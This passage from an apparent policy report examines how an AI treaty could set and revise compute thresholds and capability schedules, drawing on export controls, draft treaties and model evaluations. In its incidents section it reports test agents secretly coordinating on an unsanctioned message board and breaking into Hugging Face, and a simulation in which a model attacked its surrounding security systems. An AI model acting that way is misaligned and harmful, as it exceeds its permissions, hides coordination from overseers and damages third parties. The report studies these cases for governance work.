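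The list includes a performance limit for computers. A machine above the limit isn't banned from export, but the seller may need a licence, depending on the destination. The table shows how members raised the limit for general-purpose digital computers and when the United States published its matching rules.

| Members agreed | Limit | US rule published |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, under COCOM | 12.5 MTOPS | 1991 |
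| By early 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | March 2002 |
| December 2005 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 1.5 weighted teraflops | June 2011 |
| December 2011 | 3 weighted teraflops | July 2012 |
| December 2013 | 8 weighted teraflops | August 2014 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 weighted teraflops | September 2016 |

The US rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised the threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in a single step, to match the level that members had agreed. The new limit was more than 2,000 times the 1991 limit. The end of the Cold War explains part of the early loosening, but the increases continued long afterwards. By the early 2020s the limit had reached 70 weighted teraflops, over 90 times the figure set in 2005.

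National procedures added to the delay. The increase agreed in December 2009 took 18 months to reach American exporters (Federal Register, 2011). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, US law also required the president to send Congress a report on the new level. For the December 2015 increase, the president sent the report on 1 June 2016, and the Federal Register published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) in September. In the meantime, American companies could need licences for machines that competitors elsewhere might already be selling freely. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) says that adopting the agreed changes lets US companies compete on equal terms.

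### Why MTOPS stopped working

By 2001, American officials had concluded that MTOPS was no longer a useful basis for export controls. The main problem was that a buyer could import many computers that were each below the limit and link them into a cluster well above it. Lowering the limit would not have solved this, because the computers were ordinary products sold around the world.

Mass-market computers were also reaching the limit by themselves. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, with pictures of tanks and boasted that US export rules treated it as a supercomputer. Officials can't realistically track a product that shops sell by the thousand, and requiring licences for it would mainly have reduced American companies' sales.

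MTOPS was also a poor measure of useful power. Officials calculated it from a machine's design, without testing how well the machine ran programs. Two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a demanding task such as simulating a nuclear explosion, depending on how quickly their processors exchanged data.

In December 2005, Wassenaar's members replaced the formula. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, is expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second), according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, three times the weight of other processors. Members hoped to distinguish specialised supercomputers from large collections of ordinary machines.

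The limit still went out of date under the new unit. Members doubled it in 2009 and again in 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records another increase in 2013. The formula also reflects the hardware of 2005. AI chips mostly use low-precision arithmetic, which the formula doesn't count, and in October 2022 the United States set separate national limits for them.

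Around 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, complained that officials had raised the limits without properly assessing what foreign militaries could do with faster computers. The criticism was fair, because a weapons simulation doesn't become less dangerous when desktop computers get faster. But officials also had a good answer, since a control that buyers can easily avoid provides little security at any level. The increases are therefore better evidence of what governments could enforce than of what they considered safe.

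### Consensus since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made Wassenaar's consensus rule much harder to work with. Russia is a member, so it can block new controls, including those that other members want partly to keep technology from Russia. Members have still agreed on some technical changes, but the United States and its allies have increasingly coordinated their most important new controls outside Wassenaar.

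In September 2024, the United States introduced national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier licensing for countries that adopted equivalent rules. The EU added similar items to its common list in 2025. Wassenaar has never prevented members from setting stricter national controls. The disadvantages are that exporters may face different lists in different countries, and members that haven't adopted these controls can keep selling.

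### When does a number go out of date?

The Montreal limits kept their meaning because the parties knew they were working toward zero consumption of CFCs, which means the same thing in any year, however technology changes. The parties could disagree about the date and the exemptions, but they didn't need to keep redrawing the boundary between harmful and harmless amounts. A limit on computers has to separate unusual machines from common ones, and that boundary moves as technology improves. A limit on AI training compute would have the same problem.

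Both kinds of limit depend on a formula as well as a number. The Montreal parties count each gas according to how much ozone it destroys, and in 1995 they lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. The way Wassenaar weights processors also affects which computers exceed its limit. Governments that update only the number may end up limiting the wrong thing.

Failure to agree also has different effects under the Montreal Protocol and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under the Protocol, scheduled cuts go ahead unless the parties act to change them. The 1987 text specified that the planned 50% cut in CFCs would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Under Wassenaar, the existing limit stays in place, so each new generation of faster computers brings more ordinary products under licensing. Governments can approve those licences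 freely, but they still spend time on paperwork for machines that nobody considers dangerous.

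## Could an AI treaty keep a compute threshold in a revisable annex?

A compute threshold would fit easily into a revisable annex, because it is a single number that governments could change without changing the treaty's duties. Keeping the number meaningful would be harder, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so an unrevised limit would allow more capable models every year. No treaty in force limits training compute, but researchers have drafted several that would.

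### What a compute limit measures

Training compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic step. The total depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

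Inspectors can enforce a compute threshold before a model exists by counting chips and reviewing the training plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit abilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

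Larger data centres are easier to detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

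Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Counting only the first stage of training also leaves out later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks. MIRI's draft treaty counts these stages and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

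The count also leaves out the computation used to run a model after training. Some models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and a new way of prompting an old model can improve its results without further training. Scher and colleagues accept that a shift towards this kind of computation would make their limits less effective.

The draft closes one loophole by preventing developers from lowering their operation counts by switching to less precise arithmetic, which the export formula for computers ignored. Under *Article II* of the version published online, inspectors use the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

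### Talks in late 2026

Governments don't appear to be negotiating a compute limit. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

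When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no agreement on training. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with a shared cap. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

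AI companies have been more open to limits. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all called for slower development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest to agree on, followed by testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. The hardest would be a substantial limit on the overall pace of development, which MIRI's draft would impose.

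AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. This work would prepare for an agreement without committing anyone to a particular compute threshold.

### Who could change the number in the draft treaties?

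MIRI published its full draft in November 2025. A different version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both versions ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report training above 10²². They differ on who can revise these figures.

| | Full report | Online version |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute limits | Technical body, but the United States or China can veto | Technical secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council |
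| Changing the main text | Consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Acceptance by every party, or a Council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days |
| Allowing exceptions to the ban | Technical body, subject to the same veto | Two-thirds of the Executive Council |
| Approving training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Approved after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time |

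Both versions put the limits in the treaty's text rather than in an annex. Scher and colleagues did this to make the proposal concrete, and suggest that a real treaty might keep such details elsewhere. In practice, the limits would still work like those in an annex, since a technical body could change them without amending the treaty.

Under the full report, the United States and China could also amend the main text for all parties. Other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty can respond faster if fewer governments have to agree. The online version gives the other parties more power over the main text. Its *Article XIV* resembles the no-objection procedure for changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

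The full report has a faster route for emergencies. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would set a global "compute cap", banning the development of AI systems above an agreed threshold. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty, under which developers above the threshold would face audits and a network of national AI safety institutes could halt their work if the risks were unacceptable. An outdated threshold would harm legitimate developers less under this treaty than under a ban, because models above it could still go ahead. But dangerous models below the threshold would not be audited.

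Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should raise a compute limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end because it had done its job. Finke compares several possible conditions for an AI treaty:

- **A fixed end date** is easy to verify but says little about whether AI has become safe.
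- **Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness** is the most accurate test, but governments would find it harder to agree on when it had been met.
- **An absence of AI accidents** is weak evidence that larger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident deliberately.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that notice period partly because the fastest-built leading AI data centre had taken about four months to construct. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters.

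### How do domestic laws update their thresholds?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, has three months to block the change. Either can extend that period by three months.

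The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose one. An imperfect threshold therefore does less damage than it would in a ban. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a study of compute thresholds in 2025, and MIRI drew on it when explaining the case for using FLOP.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires developers to disclose safety information and report serious incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. From 2027 a state department must review the definition of these models every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure.

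MIRI's ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the EU and California let developers train models above their thresholds if they meet certain duties. A government can set a low threshold for safety reports without much harm, but a ban set too low could stop useful work.

Regulators also face pressure both to raise a compute threshold and to lower it. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models, which gives developers a reason to ask for a higher one, as happened with export limits on computers. But if developers can now train a dangerous model with less compute, regulators have a safety reason to lower the threshold.

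### How quickly would a fixed limit loosen?

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical caps. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That number didn't need regular revision, because a kiloton is the same amount of explosive energy in any year. A compute limit, by contrast, restricts what goes into a model, and developers can build increasingly capable models with the same amount of compute.

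The usual estimate, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could in three years train a model as capable as one that would need 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the permitted ability constant over those three years, governments would have to lower the limit to 10²⁴ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

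The real rate may be higher. MIRI says more recent data suggest a "much faster" fall but gives no figure, so the table uses sixfold and tenfold rates as illustrations. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would need to reach the lowered limit. A cluster of that size could stay outside monitored facilities under MIRI's draft.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Equivalent training allowed after 2 years | After 3 years | Limit needed after 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
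|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours |

The last column matters most for enforcement. At the treaty's start, an unmonitored cluster would need two years to break the 10²⁴ limit, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing. Three years later, it could break the lowered limit in less than a month, even at the slowest rate in the table. At that rate, the limit would fall to 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no reporting, in a little over four years. At the tenfold rate, this would take two years.

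These calculations assume steady progress, but a single discovery can have a large effect. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A limit that a treaty body revised once a year could therefore be badly out of date within a few months of a revision.

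Progress might also slow under a treaty. MIRI's draft bans research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI, and it would limit monitored developers to approved techniques. If these rules worked, the limit might not have to fall threefold a year. But governments would then rely on a research ban, and compliance with that is much harder to check than the number of chips.

### Who should revise the number?

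The right procedure depends partly on how much the limit would loosen while governments waited for a decision. The table shows the longest wait under several rules, measured from just after a chance to change the limit has passed.

| Procedure | Longest wait | Loosening at 3 times a year | Loosening at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP every two years, change in force a year later | 3 years | 27 times | 1,000 times |
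| COP every year, change in force six months later | 18 months | 5 times | 32 times |
| Technical body proposes at any time, parties have 45 days to object, change in force 45 days later | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Emergency order by the head of the technical body | None | None | None |

The first row resembles the Stockholm Convention's timetable, which would be far too slow here. The third uses the anti-doping convention's deadlines. Changing the limit could take longer under any of these rules, because experts would first have to agree that it was out of date.

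**A vote of all the parties** would give smaller countries a say in a rule that affects them. But most countries don't train leading models, so they could vote for a strict limit that would hardly restrict them. The United States and China would probably demand a veto or an opt-out in return. An opt-out would be especially harmful because a country with enough chips could train a dangerous model on its own, much as a fishing fleet can exceed a catch limit.

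Other countries would have some influence over a country that opted out, because they could cut off its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one other, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Other countries would have less influence over a country that already had a large stock of chips or its own suppliers.

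**A small council** could act quickly and would include the governments whose companies matter most. The main drawback of the two-country council in MIRI's full report is that either member could block a reduction while the existing limit grew looser. The council would also let two governments decide which models companies everywhere else could train. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected to a few powerful labs in one country setting limits for everyone under Amodei's plan.

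**An automatic formula** could cut the limit every year without a vote, like the scheduled reductions in the Montreal Protocol, but it could cut at the wrong rate. Suppose it cut the limit threefold a year while the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell tenfold. After three years, the limit would allow training equivalent to 37 times what governments intended. If research restrictions slowed the fall to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same formula would make the limit eight times stricter than intended after three years.

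**A technical body with a right of objection** could use new evidence to correct such mistakes. MIRI's draft would let its technical body test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to see how capable a model a given amount of compute now produces. But monitored developers would be allowed to use only approved techniques, so tests of their models might reveal little about what a secret project could do with newer ones.

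The best arrangement would probably combine a default yearly cut, set in the treaty, with adjustments by the technical body when its tests showed a different rate. Governments would have a short period to object, and the default cut would apply if they blocked an adjustment. A dispute would affect only the size of the cut, whereas under the proposal in MIRI's full report it could prevent any cut.

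### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

A limit that is too high could allow an irreversible catastrophe, whereas a limit that is too low causes some delay, and governments can usually raise it. This is a good reason to require a larger majority to loosen the limit than to tighten it. Similarly, the CITES parties are more cautious about reducing a species' protection than about increasing it.

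MIRI's full report requires consensus in the Executive Council to raise or lower the compute limit. Scher and colleagues say this protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. The rule prevents the United States or China from raising the limit alone, but if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, either country can weaken the treaty by refusing to lower the limit. A consensus rule works better if planned cuts take effect without a vote and governments need consensus to stop them.

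There are also good arguments against making a limit too easy to tighten. A lower limit would favour countries with the best algorithms over those that relied on more chips, so a government might support a cut for competitive reasons. Finke also warns that some groups could work to keep restrictions in place after advanced AI had become safe to develop. Governments may refuse to join if they see no realistic way for the limit to rise again.

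Finke's five-year term deals with that worry, but if the parties can't agree on an extension, the treaty ends and every limit disappears without anyone voting to loosen it. The existing limits could instead stay in force during negotiations, perhaps for no more than a year, so that no government could end them immediately by refusing to agree.

### The case against compute limits

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to regulate. In a 2024 essay on compute thresholds, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A small model trained on better data can outperform a larger one. Any threshold may therefore restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

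MIRI concedes much of this, saying that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need and that its own figures are a best guess. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible response is to brake. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ is a better threshold than 10²³ or 10²⁵.

A commenter on MIRI's explanation argued that if a superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, one H100 could train it in little more than a day, and enforcement would be close to impossible. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

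The political objections are also serious. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the international cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in current conditions. A limit would delay useful applications, and monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but think uncontrolled development is more likely to concentrate power.

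Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler offered a narrower defence in 2024, arguing that training compute is a good first filter for deciding which models need closer examination, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what a developer must do. Most of the criticisms are weaker against such a filter, because an examiner can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. A filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold, so the number would need regular revision even if the treaty banned nothing.

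The case for a strict ban is strongest during the short period when training a dangerous model still takes thousands of chips that inspectors can find. A revisable annex could help governments use that period but couldn't extend it indefinitely, because lowering the threshold again would make little difference once a few unmonitored chips were enough.

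## What evidence would put an AI capability on a treaty schedule?

Before listing an AI capability, governments would need evidence that it could do serious harm. Then, each time a developer built a new model, they would need evidence to decide whether it had that capability. AI companies already make both judgements for themselves, but their test results are often inconclusive.

A schedule entry would name an ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. It would also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which duties such as tighter security or restricted access begin. Training compute could be a first filter for which models to test.

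A listed chemical such as sarin is the same molecule in every country, and a laboratory can identify it from a sample. Inspectors with a complete copy of an AI model would still have to run it and interpret the results. The model's capabilities depend on the tools, instructions and computing time they give it, and its developer can change those capabilities with further training. A chemist who finds no sarin in a sample can be fairly sure it contains little or none, but inspectors who find no dangerous capability in a model may have used the wrong method.

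### The nearest existing lists

Company policies are the closest equivalents to a treaty schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that go with them. The EU has two more lists, in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and in Annex III of the AI Act.

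| List | What is on it | Who decides whether an item qualifies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Tests, internal review and a written argument about risk |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | The company, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Benchmarks and expert assessments |
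| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, evading oversight | An internal governance body | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and its own research progress |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The developer's tests, usually with outside evaluators |
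| EU AI Act, Annex III | Uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, education and policing | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Eleven factors, including reported harm |

The companies define similar capabilities differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Google's threshold requires a model to do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost as people. A model that cost four times as much as the staff it replaced could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

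OpenAI has the closest thing to written criteria for listing a capability. Zvi Mowshowitz lists five in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The Decoder reports that a capability must meet all five. OpenAI keeps other capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, in a separate research category while it works on threat models and tests.

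Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects that these criteria cover only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. This weakness matters more in a company policy than in a treaty. A company can respond to a vague worry by being more careful, but governments could hardly enforce a duty that began at a level nobody could measure.

The company lists also change much faster than treaties do. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its change log shows that it split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025 and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A company that is free to revise its own policy can also weaken its duties. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current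 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A treaty that bound every developer would deal with that problem directly.

The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess four named risks, but lets them set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Annex III of the AI Act is closer to a treaty schedule because a public authority controls it. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. This resembles the 1961 drug convention's test of similarity to listed drugs.

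The Commission must also weigh the system's benefits, any harm that has already occurred, how severe and widespread future harm could be, whether people can avoid depending on the system, and whether its effects are reversible. But these criteria apply to uses, which are easier to identify than abilities. A company has to say what its hiring software is for, whereas a general model may be able to do things its developer never planned.

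### How good are the tests?

OpenAI's rating of its model Astra is the best-documented threshold decision so far. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how far the model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

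Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and separately gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. This is the strongest evidence because it closely matches the definition. But a government that opposed the rating could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI could use its own judgement here, but a treaty body would need a rule about how many systems are enough.

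The UK government's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Such trends help governments decide when to start a review, but success on apprentice-level tasks is weak evidence that a model could attack well-protected targets.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, in the two years between Stockholm Convention meetings, a 27-hour horizon would grow about a hundredfold to 2,700 hours, which is more than a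 year of full-time work.

A time horizon stays useful longer than a benchmark because testers can add longer tasks, but it is a poor basis for a schedule entry on its own. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have easily checked answers, so a model that can complete a week-long programming task might still be of little help in a biology laboratory.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a more general problem, which they attribute to Luca Righetti. If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing them. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. Righetti suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model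 helps non-experts do the practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind with harmless tasks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work either with mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either.

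An earlier kind of trial gave more worrying results. The 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 describes trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those using only the internet. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve a written plan without giving a novice the skill to carry it out.

### Developers' judgements and real incidents

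When tests are inconclusive, a developer has to decide what they mean. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Google also acknowledges in its framework that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, show where such judgements matter most. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is significant help to people with basic technical training. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which requires a model to do the work of one of the few hundred or so specialists who could develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19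 or worse. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

To assess automated research, a company can also examine its own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it. This evidence is more direct than a benchmark, but only the company can collect it.

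Real incidents are harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The break-in showed that the agents could attack a real company's systems and would do so without permission.

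After a single incident, a review committee would want to know whether it could happen again. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into a simulation where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so a schedule entry based only on ability would rank the two models in the opposite order from one based on behavior.

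The incident also suggests that a threshold can be too high. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the break-in. A schedule entry that started at Critical would therefore not have covered the agents responsible.

### An illustrative entry for biological weapons

The table shows a draft entry based loosely on Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The figure of "twice as often" is only an example.

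| Part of the entry | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Helping people with basic scientific training make and use a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties |
| Level | With the model's help, novices complete harmless substitute laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet |
| Duties | Notify the treaty body, block dangerous requests, protect the model from theft and allow outside testing |
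| Exemption | Access for approved laboratories working on vaccines, diagnosis or defence |

A review committee could take the entry through the same three stages that the Stockholm Convention uses for chemicals.

OpenAI's five criteria could serve as the screening tests. The risk is plausible and severe, and an epidemic can't be reversed once it has spread. The risk is partly measurable, since researchers can test laboratory skills but can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. The evidence is weakest on whether the danger is net new, because novices in the 2026 trial did no better overall with AI. The entry would probably still pass, because screening requires only evidence of a dangerous property, and the trials of written plans and Anthropic's rating of Opus 5.5 provide some.

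**Risk profile.** The committee would then have to decide whether serious harm was likely, and the evidence does not settle that question. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their results are therefore consistent with anything from AI reducing a novice's chances of success by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

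A larger trial would narrow the range. If 6.6% of the internet group completed the full set, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly four times as many people as took part in 2025. The models tested would also be old by the time the committee read the result, as they were when Hong's result appeared about six months after the laboratory work. Even a perfect trial wouldn't measure how many people want to make such a weapon.

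Anthropic already uses some possible safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. To assess these measures, the committee would have to compare their benefits with the burden on legitimate biologists, for example by measuring how often the filters stop harmless work.

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that the burden of safeguards can be substantial. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it checks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework did not yet specify how the company would respond to a Critical model. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI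 paused some work while it strengthened its controls. A treaty entry should state the duties it imposes in advance, so that governments don't have to negotiate them while a dangerous model awaits release.

Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) need different treatment, because once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can reliably recall the copies. The test would have to come before publication, and the main measure would be to withhold the weights.

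### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Who must prove what could decide whether the draft entry covered a model. If the only evidence about the model were the results that Hong and colleagues obtained, a government could not prove that the model doubled novices' success, because the best estimate is that it multiplied success by 1.4. The developer could not prove that the model fell short of doubling it either, because the plausible range extends above 2.

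Scholefield and colleagues found the same disagreement among researchers. Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead.

Companies have sometimes accepted the burden of proof themselves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced restrictions on Astra for the same reason. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating 25 days later.

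A treaty could divide the burden of proof between governments and developers. A government nominating a capability would have to show a plausible route to severe harm and some test evidence that models were approaching that capability. Once the parties had listed it, each developer of a large enough model would have to show that the model was below the threshold. This seems fair because the developer has the model and can test it most easily, while the nominating government cannot test models that don't yet exist.

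The second burden could become impossible to meet, because no developer can prove that nobody will ever find a way to get dangerous help from a model. The treaty would have to define what counts as enough evidence, such as the model failing a set of tests after skilled outsiders had spent a stated amount of time trying to make it succeed. Small developers might also need help paying for tests.

### Forecasts or demonstrated harm?

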